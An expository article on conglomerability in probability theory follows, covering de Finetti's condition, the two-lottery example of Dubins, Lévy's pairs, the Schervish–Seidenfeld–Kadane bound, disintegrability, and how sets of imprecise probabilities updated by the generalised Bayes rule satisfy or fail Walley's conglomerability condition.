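# Conglomerability of Imprecise Probabilities When Conditioning on Test Outcomes

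## Conditioning a set of probabilities on the outcomes of a test

Conglomerability is a condition in probability theory that links the belief someone holds before a test to the beliefs that the possible results would produce. For example, it requires that if every possible result would leave you at least 99% confident of something, you must be at least 99% confident of it now. The condition holds for a test with finitely many possible results, but it can fail when there are infinitely many. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician and one of the founders of the subjective theory of probability, discovered this in 1930.

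The question gets harder when a belief is a range. An engineer may think that a pump has a probability between 0.9 and 0.99 of surviving its first year, and have no good reason to pick a number in between. Statisticians usually represent such an imprecise belief by a set of probabilities, and they update every member of the set when a result comes in. This gives a lower and an upper probability before the test, and another such pair for each possible result. The condition that today's belief lies within the range of the later ones can then be read in several ways, and under one of them it can fail even when the test has only two results.

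### Partitions, additivity and gambles

A partition divides all the possibilities into cells, exactly one of which is true. The possible outcomes of a test form a partition. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* gives the example of a game-show finalist who draws a ball from an urn and wins 10,000 euros if it is green, 5,000 if it is red and nothing if it is black. The three colours form a partition, and so do "green" and "not green", the outcomes of a cruder test.

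Suppose the urn holds 5 green balls, 4 red and 1 black, and the draw is fair, so the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The conditional probability of an event A given a cell B is P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), the share of B's probability that also belongs to A. A finalist who learns that the ball is not green should give red a probability of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

A probability is finitely additive when the probabilities of finitely many exclusive events add up. If red has probability 0.4 and black 0.1, "red or black" has probability 0.5. Countable additivity extends this rule to infinite sequences of exclusive events. If someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, the first head comes on toss one with probability 1/2, on toss two with probability 1/4, on toss three with probability 1/8 and so on. Under countable additivity, the probability of a head on some toss is the sum of this series,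 which is 1. Finite additivity alone does not require this. A merely finitely additive probability can even give each whole number probability zero and the set of all whole numbers probability one. De Finetti refused to make countable additivity an axiom. This choice matters because a single probability can fail to be conglomerable in a countable partition (one whose cells can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) only if it is merely finitely additive.

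A gamble, such as the finalist's prize, is a bounded reward whose size depends on which possibility is true. An event can also be treated as a gamble that pays 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. With the urn above, the expected value of the prize is 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.4 × 5,000 = 7,000 euros. De Finetti called such an expected value a prevision and interpreted it as a fair price, at which the finalist would be equally willing to buy or sell the prize.

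### Beliefs that cover a range

Many people have no single fair price for a bet. Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* describes someone who will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth one euro if some event occurs, and who will sell the same ticket for 70 cents or more. Between those prices, the person is not committed to either trade. The person's lower probability for the event is therefore 0.3, and their upper probability is 0.7.

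The same idea applies to any gamble f. Its lower prevision, written L(f) here, is the highest number such that one would buy f at any price below it. Its upper prevision U(f) is the lowest number such that one would sell f at any price above it. The definitions leave open whether one would trade at exactly L(f) or U(f). Selling f is the same as buying −f, so U(f) = −L(−f), and every result about lower previsions has a corresponding result about upper ones.

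These prices can come from a credal set, a set of probabilities that together represent the belief. Suppose the finalist cannot tell whether the urn holds 5 green, 4 red and 1 black, or 2 green, 6 red and 2 black. The expected prize is 7,000 euros on the first composition and 5,000 on the second, so L = 5,000 and U = 7,000. Red has a lower probability of 0.4 and an upper probability of 0.6. Theorists usually add every mixture of the two compositions to the set, which changes none of these numbers.

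Lower previsions do not add up as single probabilities do. Green has lower probability 0.2 and black has 0.1, yet "green or black" has 0.4. The composition with the fewest green balls is the one with more black balls, so no single member of the set gives both events their lowest values. What survives is an inequality called super-additivity:

L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g).

The theory covers gambles as well as events because the lower and upper probabilities of events can fail to capture part of a belief. Wheeler gives two credal sets for how a tossed soup can will land: on its base, on its side or upside down. The two sets agree on the lower and upper probability of every event. But a gamble that pays 1 if the can lands on its side and loses 1 if it lands upside down has an upper prevision of 0.45 under one set and 0.35 under the other.

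The generalised Bayes rule conditions every member of the credal set on the test result and takes the lowest and highest resulting probabilities. For the urn, learning "not green" moves red to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 on the first composition and to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 on the second, so the interval for red goes from 0.4–0.6 to 0.75–0.8. The lower probability is the minimum of the members' ratios, which can differ from the ratio of the lower probabilities. In Miranda's example of a three-horse race, horse a has a lower probability of winning of 0.1, and "a or b" has a lower probability of 0.4. If the third horse drops out, the lower probability of a becomes 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, because members that give a its lowest probability, 0.1, can give b as much as 0.4. Dividing the two lower probabilities would incorrectly give 0.25.

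The ratio is undefined for any member of the set that gives the observed cell probability zero. The theory in the statistician Peter Walley's 1991 book is very cautious in this case. If a cell has lower probability zero, the least committal belief after observing it is only what the cell itself guarantees. Suppose the finalist also considers it possible that the urn contains ten green balls. "Not green" then has lower probability zero, and the lower prevision of the prize after that result drops from 3,750 euros to 0, the worst prize in the cell.

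### Conglomerability for one probability, and the finite case

A single probability P is conglomerable in a partition when every event A satisfies

inf P(A | B) ≤ P(A) ≤ sup P(A | B),

where inf and sup are the lowest and highest values over all the cells B (or, if the list is infinite and has no lowest or highest member, the bounds that the values approach). Berti, Miranda and Rigo (2017), in *Basic ideas underlying conglomerability and disintegrability*, state the condition for gambles, with f in place of A, and trace it to de Finetti. Miranda and Zaffalon, in *Conglomerable coherence*, date the discovery that it can fail to 1930, and they stress how odd the failure is: the present expectation cannot then be any kind of mixture of the later ones.

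*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025), on a family of methods that attach error rates to predictions, treats conglomerability as a minimal requirement for stable updating as data arrive. Without it, someone can favour a bet after every possible observation even though they did not favour it beforehand.

The formula always holds for a finite partition, because P(A) is an average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of the cells. For example, a test might have three possible results, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that would leave someone 99%, 99.5% and 99.9% confident, respectively. Their confidence before the test is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.995 + 0.2 × 0.999 = 0.9933. An average cannot be lower than the smallest number averaged, so the answer to the opening question is yes.

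A probability is disintegrable in the partition when its present expectations are weighted averages of this kind. Dubins (1975), in *Finitely Additive Conditional Probabilities, Conglomerability and Disintegrations*, proved that conglomerability and disintegrability are equivalent, even in infinite partitions, when both are required for all gambles. The equivalence can fail when they are required only for events. Berti and colleagues give a probability that is conglomerable for every event but not disintegrable.

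Each member of a credal set has its own weights, so the proof for lower previsions cannot use a single average, but it still takes only two lines. Let B also stand for the gamble that pays 1 if the cell B is true and 0 otherwise. Then B(f − c) is the gamble of buying f at price c, with the purchase called off unless B is true. Suppose the partition is finite and L(f | B) ≥ c for every cell B.

1. Every member P of the credal set values the piece B(f − c) at P(B) × (P(f | B) − c), or at 0 if P(B) = 0. Neither is negative, so L(B(f − c)) ≥ 0.
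2. The pieces add up to f − c, so super-additivity gives L(f) − c = L(f − c) ≥ the sum of the L(B(f − c)) ≥ 0. Hence L(f) ≥ c.

The two-composition urn illustrates the proof. The lower prevision of the prize is 10,000 euros after "green" and 3,750 after "not green", so c = 3,750. The "green" piece pays 6,250 if the ball is green, and its lower prevision is 0.2 × 6,250 = 1,250. The "not green" piece pays 1,250 on red and loses 3,750 on black. Its expected value is 125 under the first composition and 0 under the second, so its lower prevision is 0. The two lower previsions sum to 1,250, and L(f) is 3,750 + 1,250 = 5,000.

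With f as the event in the opening question and c as 0.99, the proof also answers that question for imprecise beliefs. If someone's lower probability for the event would be at least 0.99 whichever of finitely many results the test gave, it is at least 0.99 today.

The second line depends on finiteness, because super-additivity covers the sum of two gambles and, by repetition, of any finite number, but not of infinitely many. The two leading theories of lower previsions differ mainly on whether to allow infinite sums. The philosopher Peter Williams, who extended de Finetti's work to lower previsions in the 1970s, counted only finite sums of acceptable deals as acceptable. Walley also accepted infinite sums of deals that belong to different cells of one partition, reasoning that only one of the deals will ever take effect. Miranda and Zaffalon point out that the two theories coincide when the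 space of possibilities is finite.

### Three conditions that share a name

For an imprecise belief, "today's belief lies within the range of the later beliefs" could mean any of the following. The formulas are for an event A, and "lowest" and "highest" again mean inf and sup in an infinite partition.

1. The span condition: today's interval lies inside the span of the later intervals. The lowest L(A | B) is no higher than L(A), and the highest U(A | B) is no lower than U(A).
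2. The no-certain-drop condition: today's lower probability is no higher than the highest later lower probability. In a finite partition this means that at least one result would leave the lower probability where it is or raise it.
3. The member condition: every probability in the credal set is conglomerable.

When the credal set has only one member, the lower and upper probabilities are equal and all three conditions reduce to de Finetti's formula. The no-certain-drop condition gives half of the formula directly, and applying it to the event "not A" gives the other half. This is probably why the same word is used for all three conditions. They are no longer equivalent when the set has more than one member.

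The span condition always holds in a finite partition under the generalised Bayes rule. The two-line proof shows this when c is the lowest of the later lower probabilities, and the mirror-image argument covers the upper ones. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, prove it for countable partitions as well, provided that the members of the credal set are countably additive. They apply the law of total probability only to the member that gives A its lowest probability today. It follows that no such test can guarantee an interval strictly inside today's interval. If it could, one could discard the excluded values now, without running the test.

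The no-certain-drop condition can fail for a test with two outcomes. Gong and Meng work through an old puzzle about three prisoners on death row, here called X, Y and Z. A fair lottery has picked one of them for parole, and only the guard knows which. X asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the guard answers truthfully. If Y or Z has the parole, the guard must name the other. If X has it, the guard can name either, and X doesn't know how the guard would choose. Let d be the probability that the guard would name Y in that case. Then X's chance of parole is d/(1 + d) if the guard names Y and (1 − d)/(2 − d) if the guard names Z.

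| d | X's chance after "Y" | X's chance after "Z" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Before the guard answers, every member of the credal set gives X a probability of 1/3. After either answer, the members give X probabilities ranging from 0 to 1/2. X's lower probability is therefore certain to drop from 1/3 to 0, so the no-certain-drop condition fails. The span condition holds, since 1/3 lies between 0 and 1/2. The member condition also holds, because for each value of d, the average of X's probabilities after the two answers, weighted by how likely each answer is, equals 1/3. For example, when d = 1, the guard says "Y" with probability 2/3, and the average is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

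The table also shows why the two-line proof does not carry over here. The lower probability of 0 after "Y" comes from the row d = 0, and the lower probability of 0 after "Z" comes from the row d = 1. No row has a 0 in both columns. Taking the lowest probability after each answer therefore means using two assumptions about the guard that cannot both be true, which Gong and Meng regard as a kind of overfitting in the generalised Bayes rule. When the range of probabilities widens like this on every outcome, it is called dilation. Pedersen and Wheeler note in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions* that, by contrast, a single probability can fail conglomerability only on an infinite partition.

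The span condition is worth stating because other updating rules violate it in the same puzzle. Dempster's rule, from the theory of belief functions, calculates the upper probability of A given B by dividing the highest probability of "A and B" by the highest probability of B. It moves X's chance to exactly 1/2 after either answer. The Geometric rule calculates the lower probability by dividing the lowest values instead, and moves the chance to 0 after either answer. Both rules can lead to a sure loss. Suppose X bets according to Dempster's rule, and a ticket pays one euro if X gets parole. Before the guard answers, X values the ticket at a third of a euro and will sell it for 40 cents. After either answer, X values it at 50 cents and will buy it back for 45, losing 5 cents in every case. The generalised Bayes rule prevents this sure loss, but its intervals can widen whatever the outcome.

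The member condition always holds in a finite partition, because every single probability is conglomerable there, but it can fail in an infinite one. It does not guarantee the no-certain-drop condition, as the prisoners example shows, but it does guarantee the span condition. If every member satisfies de Finetti's formula, the member with the lowest probability today cannot lie below all of its own later values. The span condition does not guarantee the member condition. Berti and colleagues reproduce an example of Walley's in which a credal set built from two probabilities satisfies both Walley's own version of conglomerability and the span condition, although none of its members is conglomerable.

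## Two lotteries over the natural numbers: how a single probability fails

The simplest example of the failure comes from a letter Lester Dubins wrote to Leonard Savage. Pedersen and Wheeler trace its first appearance in print to a 1972 book by de Finetti. A fair coin selects one of two lotteries, and the selected lottery draws a whole number from 1 upwards. You see the number but not the coin. Lottery E draws the number n with probability 2^−n, so the number 1 comes up half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, and so on. The other lottery gives every number probability zero, although it is certain to draw some number.

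### Every number points to the same lottery

The rival gives each number probability zero and the whole set probability 1. It is therefore only finitely additive, because infinitely many zeros add up to zero. *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2026) contains a proof that such probabilities exist. We can picture the rival as a fair draw from the numbers 1 to N, with N growing without limit. The chance of any particular number is 1/N, which shrinks to zero. The chance of an even number approaches one half, and the chance of some number or other stays at 1.

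De Finetti thought that a theory of probability should permit such a lottery. According to Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, de Finetti reasoned that everyone accepts a fair draw from a finite list, but that for an infinite list countable additivity forces people to put nearly all of their probability on finitely many numbers, whatever they believe.

Before the draw, E has probability 1/2. For any number n,

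P(E and n) = 1/2 × 2^−n = 2^−(n+1), and P(rival and n) = 1/2 × 0 = 0.

Hence P(E | n) = 2^−(n+1) / (2^−(n+1) + 0) = 1. You will be certain that the coin selected E whichever number comes up, yet your current probability that it did is 1/2. Your probability function is therefore not conglomerable.

The cells of this partition are the possible numbers, and their probabilities are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only 1/2. The other half of the probability belongs to the rival, and none of it falls on any particular number. Multiplying each conditional probability by its cell's probability and adding the results still gives 1/2, the correct value of P(E). In a finite partition this sum would be an average of the conditional probabilities, but here it is not, because the cell probabilities add up to less than 1.

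If the rival had drawn fairly from the first million numbers, any number from 20 upwards would have favoured it over E. The infinite rival has no such crossover point, so no number favours it.

Someone who uses the conditional probabilities to guess which lottery produced the number always guesses E, and expects beforehand to be right half the time. Someone else guesses E for numbers up to 10 and the rival for anything larger. This second person's probability of being wrong is 1/2 × 2^−10, or about 0.0005, which is the probability that the coin selects E and E then draws a number above 10. De Finetti recommended betting rules of this kind, and he regarded the example as a surprise that people get used to. Howson replies that the rules don't resolve the conflict between giving E a probability of 1/2 now and being certain that this probability will later be 1, and he considers the belief inconsistent.

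### Lévy's pairs

An example by the French mathematician Paul Lévy shows why a change that repairs the belief for one test, such as giving E probability 1 from the start, can fail for another.

The example is a belief about a pair of whole numbers (i, j) that gives every pair probability zero, but gives every value of i, and every value of j, a positive probability. A coin toss and the two lotteries can produce such a belief. If the coin lands heads, i comes from E and j from the rival. If it lands tails, i comes from the rival and j from E.

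Let A be the event that i is at most j, and suppose you learn that i = 5. The only pairs with i = 5 that lie outside A are (5, 1), (5, 2), (5, 3) and (5, 4). Four pairs of probability zero have total probability zero, so A has probability one. Suppose instead you learn that j = 5. The only pairs inside A are (1, 5) to (5, 5), which also have total probability zero, so A has probability zero. The same reasoning works for every other number.

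Conglomerability therefore requires P(A) = 1 in the partition by i and P(A) = 0 in the partition by j. No value of P(A) meets both requirements, so the belief must fail in at least one partition. Under the belief built from the coin, heads makes A certain and tails gives it probability zero, so P(A) = 1/2 and conglomerability fails in both partitions.

### How large the failure can be

How far can the present probability lie outside the range of the later ones? Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1984), in *The Extent of Non-Conglomerability of Finitely Additive Probabilities*, gave an exact answer. They used a decomposition that follows from a theorem of Yosida and Hewitt (1952), in *Finitely additive measures*. Every finitely additive probability P is a mixture

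P = (1 − w) C + w D,

where C is countably additive and D is purely finitely additive. The weight w is unique. "Purely" means that D has no countably additive part at all. An equivalent test is that, for any positive number however small, some countable partition has cells whose D-probabilities add up to less than that number. The rival lottery passes this test easily, because the individual numbers form a partition in which every cell has probability zero.

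The gap for an event A and a partition is the distance by which P(A) lies above all the conditional probabilities of A, or below all of them. By the theorem, the largest gap over all events and all countable partitions equals w. ("Largest" again includes a bound that the gaps approach.) A countably additive probability has w = 0, so it never fails in a countable partition. It can still fail in an uncountable one, depending on how one conditions on events of probability zero.

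In Dubins's example, C is lottery E, D is the rival and w is 1/2. The gap is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, the largest the theorem allows. If a biased coin selected the rival with probability 0.99, w would be 0.99, and E would have probability 0.01 before the draw and 1 afterwards, whatever number was drawn. If the coin selected the rival with probability 0.01, no countable partition could produce a gap above 0.01. In Lévy's example, w is 1 because the single pairs form a countable partition whose cells all have probability zero. The partitions by i and by j each give the belief built with the coin a gap of 1/2, so other partitions must give it gaps close to 1.

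The proof that the gap cannot exceed w is short. Suppose P(A) is more than b above P(A | B) for every cell B.

1. For every cell, P(A and B) is at most (P(A) − b) × P(B). The probabilities of the cells add up to 1 at most, so the probabilities of the events "A and B" add up to P(A) − b at most.
2. The event "not A" together with all the events "A and B" forms another countable partition. Its probabilities add up to P(not A) + P(A) − b = 1 − b at most.
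3. The countably additive part contributes its full weight, 1 − w, to the total of any countable partition. Hence 1 − w ≤ 1 − b, and b ≤ w.

If P(A) lies below the conditional probabilities instead, the same argument applies to "not A".

A variation on Dubins's lotteries illustrates the other half of the theorem, that gaps can come arbitrarily close to w. Suppose the rival draws only odd numbers, and you see only a display of half the number, rounded down. The cells are {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and so on. Let A be the event that the number is odd and at least 3. A has probability 1 under the rival and 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/128 + ... = 1/6 under E, so P(A) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 7/12. After the display, A has probability 0 in the cell {1} and 1/3 in every other cell, because each even number is twice as probable as the odd number that follows it. The gap is 7/12 − 1/3 = 1/4.

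A display that matches each even number with a more distant odd one produces a larger gap. Suppose it pairs 2 with 9, 4 with 11, 6 with 13 and so on, and puts 1, 3, 5 and 7 together in a separate cell. Let A be the event that the number is odd and at least 9. Then A has probability 0.501 before the display and at most 1/129, or 0.008, after any display. The gap is 0.494, and matching with still more distant numbers brings it arbitrarily close to 1/2. The general proof by Schervish and colleagues similarly constructs cells in which the rest of the cell outweighs the event by any chosen factor, while the purely finitely additive part keeps the event's present probability high.

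As a remedy, Howson proposes requiring that if each of countably many statements has probability one, then so does their conjunction. This rule is weaker than countable additivity. It rules out Dubins's belief, but not every failure of conglomerability. In Dubins's belief, the statement "if the number is n, the coin selected E" has probability one for every n. Together these statements imply that the coin selected E, so the rule would require that to have probability one, but its probability is 1/2. The belief in the display example, however, satisfies the rule. Every number there has positive probability, so only the statement true for every number has probability one, and the rule holds trivially.

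The 1984 theorem assumes that P assigns probabilities to a collection of events closed under countable combinations. If P takes only finitely many different values, the theorem also requires consistent conditional probabilities for cells of probability zero. It guarantees that conglomerability fails in at least one partition, but not that it fails in any particular partition. Schervish and colleagues also prove that for any finite list of countable partitions, some merely finitely additive probability is conglomerable in all of them.

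They conclude that merely finitely additive probabilities typically fail to be conglomerable. Rules that statisticians have proposed for actual use can fail too. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* gives the example of Hill's rule, which predicts the next observation directly from earlier ones. The rule assigns finitely additive probabilities, which can fail to be conglomerable.

### Weights that belong to no cell

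In an infinite partition, the weighted average that defines disintegrability has to be an integral, with the same weights for every gamble f:

P(f) = ∫ P(f | B) μ(dB).

Here μ is a probability on the cells, and the integral is a weighted average. To approximate it, we round each P(f | B) down to the nearest hundredth, which leaves finitely many values because f is bounded. We then multiply each value by the total weight of the cells that have it and add up the products. Finer rounding brings the total as close to the integral as we like. The weights μ need only be finitely additive, so part of the weight may belong to no particular cell, just as the rival's probability belongs to no particular number.

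No choice of weights makes Dubins's belief conglomerable, since an average of ones is 1 and P(E) is 1/2. But a belief can be conglomerable in a partition even when the cells' probabilities add up to less than 1, as another example from Schervish and colleagues shows. Suppose that E's tickets are red and the rival's are blue. Under Dubins's belief, red has probability 1/2 before the draw and 1 after any number. In the mirror-image belief, E's tickets are blue and the rival's are red, so the probability of red goes from 1/2 to 0. Neither belief is conglomerable in this partition, but a half-and-half mixture of them is, because red and blue are then equally probable for each number and red has probability 1/2 both before and after the draw.

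The numbers' probabilities still add up to only 1/2 in the mixture. But the missing half is now divided between red and blue in the same proportion as the half assigned to individual numbers, whereas in Dubins's belief the missing half is entirely blue and the other half entirely red. Mixing can also destroy conglomerability, since Dubins's belief is itself a mixture of two lotteries that are each conglomerable.

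Stewart and Nielsen (2021), in *Conglomerability, Disintegrability, and the Comparative Principle*, use a stricter definition, in which the average must be an ordinary infinite sum of the terms P(A | B) × P(B). The mixture of coloured tickets fails this version because the sum for red is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. They prove that the strict version is equivalent to the philosopher Kenny Easwaran's principle that no other probability should give every cell of the partition a higher value. Dubins's belief violates this principle because lottery E by itself gives every number twice the probability that the belief does.

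Dubins proved that conglomerability and disintegrability are equivalent for bounded gambles, where the weights need only be finitely additive. Disintegrability immediately implies conglomerability, since an average lies within the range of the numbers averaged. Berti and colleagues give a short proof of the converse based on de Finetti's criterion for betting.

For each gamble f, consider a side bet that, if the test shows B, pays P(f | B) − P(f), the amount by which that result would raise the expectation of f. We want weights that give every side bet an expected value of zero. By de Finetti's criterion, such weights exist if no finite combination of side bets is sure to lose at least some fixed amount. The side bets for f and g add up to the side bet for f + g, and multiples work the same way, so any finite combination is itself the side bet for a single gamble. By conglomerability, no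 single side bet can lose at least a fixed amount in every cell, so the weights exist.

This argument relies on being able to add gambles. Two events do not generally add up to an event, because their sum pays 2 when both happen. This is why conglomerability for events alone does not guarantee that the weights exist. (Unbounded gambles cause a different problem. In *On the equivalence of conglomerability and disintegrability for unbounded random variables*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane extend the equivalence to them under an additional condition.)

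In the counterexample for events from Berti and colleagues, the possibilities are the whole numbers, and the test reveals which of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on contains the true number. The pairs are coloured alternately white and black. Every number has positive probability, and the odd number in each pair is twice as probable as the even one. These probabilities add up to only 1/4. The remaining 3/4 belongs to no particular number and is distributed to give the following totals.

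| | Odd number | Even number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White pairs | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| Black pairs | 5/12 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Total | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Whichever pair the test reveals, "even" will have probability 1/3, the same as now. But given only that the pair is white, its probability is (1/12)/(1/3) = 1/4, and given only that the pair is black, it is 3/8. These differences from 1/3 cancel in the overall probability.

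The problem does not show up in the probability of any event, because that probability always lies between the event's lowest and highest conditional probabilities. If an event contains neither number from some pair, its lowest conditional probability is 0, so its present probability cannot be too low. If it contains at least one number from every pair, its present probability is at least 1/3, since the least probable way to choose one number from each pair is to take all the even ones. This is high enough if the event omits an odd number, because its lowest conditional probability is then 1/3. If the event contains every odd number, its present probability is at least 2/3, which is also its lowest conditional probability unless the event is the whole space, in which case both are 1. The same reasoning applied to the event's complement shows that its present probability is never too high.

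A bet does expose it. Suppose the bet pays 24 euros if the number is even and in a white pair, costs 12 if the number is odd and in a white pair, and pays nothing otherwise. Its expected value is 24 × 1/3 − 12 × 2/3 = 0 after any white pair, and also 0 after any black pair. Before the test, its expected value is 24 × 1/12 − 12 × 1/4 = −1, so the bet loses a euro on average even though no test result would make it look unfavourable.

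To work with events alone, one must require conglomerability within every group of cells that has positive probability, as well as across the whole partition. Berti and colleagues prove that this stronger condition is equivalent to disintegrability. The condition fails for the white pairs, because "even" has probability 1/4 given that the pair is white but 1/3 given any particular white pair.

Stewart and Nielsen obtain another counterexample by changing Dubins's rival lottery. The new rival gives most numbers a positive probability, but about 0.74 of its probability is not assigned to any particular number. Once the number n is known, lottery E has probability 1/2 + 1/2^n, which is 1 for n = 1 and 3/4 for n = 2. Every possible number would therefore raise the probability of E above its present 1/2. The belief is still conglomerable for every event, because these later probabilities come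 arbitrarily close to 1/2. It is not disintegrable, because their weighted average is about 0.68 rather than 1/2.

These examples show that conglomerability for events and disintegrability can differ in a given partition, although the 1984 paper treated them as the same property. The paper's main theorem does not depend on that equivalence, because a probability that is conglomerable for events in every countable partition has w = 0, so it is countably additive and therefore disintegrable in all of those partitions.

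## Sets of probabilities that fail, pass, or pass although no member does

Dubins's belief gives lottery E a probability of 1/2 before the draw and 1 after every possible number. The same problem arises if you are unsure about the coin. In an invented variation, you know how both lotteries work, but all you know about the coin is that it selects E with a probability w between 0.4 and 0.6. Your credal set has one member for each value of w. That member gives "E and n" the probability w × 2^−n. It gives the rival lottery the remaining probability, 1 − w, but gives "rival and n" probability zero for every n.

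Once you see the number, w cancels:

P(E | n) = (w × 2^−n) / (w × 2^−n + 0) = 1.

E's lower and upper probabilities are therefore 0.4 and 0.6 now, and both are 1 given any n. Today's interval lies below every later one, so the span condition fails, and you can lose money for certain. Today you will sell for 61 cents a ticket that pays one euro if the coin selected E. After the draw, you will buy it back for 99 cents whatever the number, losing 38 cents.

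A wider range for w, say from 0.01 to 0.99, doesn't help, because it adds imprecision only about the coin, and every member still gives E probability 1 once the number is known.

### Walley's condition

Chapter 6 of Walley's 1991 book contains the requirement that this credal set violates. Write Bf for the gamble that pays f if the cell B is true and nothing otherwise, and call a gamble acceptable if its lower prevision is at least zero. (Strictly, you might want an arbitrarily small bonus before taking it.) Let B1, B2, ... be different cells of the partition, all with positive lower probability, and suppose that L(Bn f) ≥ 0 for every n. Then Walley requires that

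L(B1 f + B2 f + ...) ≥ 0.

In words, if f is acceptable on each of these cells, the gamble pieced together from them is acceptable now. Super-additivity guarantees this for finitely many cells, so the condition can fail only when the partition is infinite.

In the coin example, let f be the deal of buying the ticket on E for 90 cents. It gains 10 cents if the coin selected E and loses 90 cents if it selected the rival. The piece of f for the number n has expected value w × 2^−n × 0.1, which is positive under every member of the set. But the pieces add up to f, whose expected value is w − 0.9, a loss of at least 30 cents under every member and 50 cents under the worst.

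Several other requirements turn out to be equivalent to this one, and they are easier to interpret. Let L(f | B) be the updated lower prevision, which is again the lowest value of f in B when B has lower probability zero. Let f* be the gamble that pays L(f | B) when B is true. This is tomorrow's buying price for f, which today is still uncertain. Walley's condition is equivalent to each of the following, required for every gamble f:

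- L(f − f*) ≥ 0. You would agree today to buy f tomorrow at tomorrow's price.
- L(f) ≥ L(f*). Today's price for f is at least today's price for tomorrow's price.
- L(f) is at least the lowest of the L(f | B).

The last of these, applied to both f and −f, is the span condition for gambles. The proof goes round in a circle.

1. Assume Walley's condition. In a cell with positive lower probability, the generalised Bayes rule makes the lower prevision of B(f − f*) exactly zero. The gamble pieced together from these cells is therefore acceptable. In the remaining cells f* is the lowest value of f, so f − f* cannot lose there. Hence L(f − f*) ≥ 0.
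2. By super-additivity, L(f) ≥ L(f − f*) + L(f*) ≥ L(f*), and L(f*) is at least the lowest value that f* can take. This gives the second and third requirements.
3. Assume the third requirement, and let f be acceptable on each of the cells B1, B2, ... and zero elsewhere. Every member of the credal set gives Bn f a non-negative expectation and Bn a positive probability, so L(f | Bn) ≥ 0. In the other cells L(f | B) = 0. The lowest of these values is at least zero, so L(f) ≥ 0, which is Walley's condition.

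Walley also proved that the condition holds exactly when some later beliefs, one for each cell, fit the present belief. Miranda and Zaffalon define fitting as L(B(f − L(f | B))) = 0 in every cell and L(f − f*) ≥ 0 overall. Someone who accepts Walley's theory therefore has no way to update a belief that fails the condition in this partition.

The requirements cover gambles as well as events, which can change whether a belief passes. The belief about white and black pairs in the previous section passes for every event but fails Walley's condition because of a single gamble.

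Martin (2023), in *Fisher's underworld and the behavioral-statistical reliability balance in scientific inference*, considers a statistician who announces a lower probability for a hypothesis after seeing the data, and who must buy a ticket on the hypothesis at some price whenever the lower probability exceeds that price. A critic who knows exactly how the statistician reasons picks the hypothesis and the price beforehand. Martin proves that if Walley's condition holds and the statistician uses the generalised Bayes rule, no choice by the critic can make the statistician's overall position unacceptable. Otherwise the critic may succeed, as in the coin example, where the critic picks E and 90 cents and the statistician buys after every number.

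### Why an inequality

If a single probability P is conglomerable and gives every cell positive probability, then P(f) = P(f*). Walley's condition gives P(f) ≥ P(f*). Applying the condition to −f gives P(f) ≤ P(f*), because a single probability has the same buying and selling price after the test.

With a credal set, replacing f with −f gives an inequality between today's *selling* price and tomorrow's selling prices. The two inequalities no longer determine a single number, so L(f) need not be as low as L(f*).

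Requiring L(f) and L(f*) to be equal would not make sense either. In the puzzle of the three prisoners, where f is the event that X gets parole, L(f) = 1/3 and L(f*) = 0. An equality requirement would rule out this belief, even though the test has only two outcomes. Walley's condition allows it, and so does not rule out a lower probability that is certain to drop after the test.

### Cells with lower probability zero

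The restriction to cells with positive lower probability decides several cases. *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2015) revisits an example from de Finetti's 1930 paper. Someone draws fairly from all the whole numbers, so "odd" has probability 1/2. The test reveals which of the cells {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12} and so on contains the number. Every cell holds one odd number and two even ones, so it seems natural to give "odd" a probability of 1/3 in each. De Finetti's formula then fails, because the overall probability of 1/2 differs from the 1/3 in every cell.

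But each cell has probability zero, so the ratio P(odd and B)/P(B) is 0/0, and the present belief does not determine what to believe after the test. Someone with the same present belief could consistently have no opinion about "odd" in any cell. Walley's condition applies to the present belief alone, and the fair draw satisfies it because cells with probability zero don't count. Walley's theory does exclude combining the fair draw with the 1/3s.

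If cells with zero lower probability counted, the condition would be far too strict. Berti and colleagues consider a gamble that is certain to lose one euro, under a probability that assigns zero to every cell. Each piece of this gamble has expected value zero and would therefore be acceptable, so the condition would require you to accept a sure loss. Miranda, Zaffalon and de Cooman (2011) study this stricter version, called strong conglomerability, in *Conglomerable Natural Extension*. It implies Walley's condition, but the rival lottery by itself violates strong conglomerability.

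The restriction also means that only countably many cells matter, because at most ten cells can have a lower probability of 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have 0.01 or more, and so on. By contrast, de Finetti's formula for single probabilities can also fail in uncountable partitions.

The restriction still has an uncomfortable consequence. In the coin example, let w range from 0 to 0.6. The new member, with w = 0, gives probability 1 to the coin having selected the rival and probability 0 to every number. Every cell now has lower probability 0, so the credal set passes automatically. After any number is drawn, your lower probability for E is 0 and your upper probability is 1, even though every member except the new one still gives E probability 1. Adding this one member turns a failure into a pass by removing everything you could have concluded from the draw.

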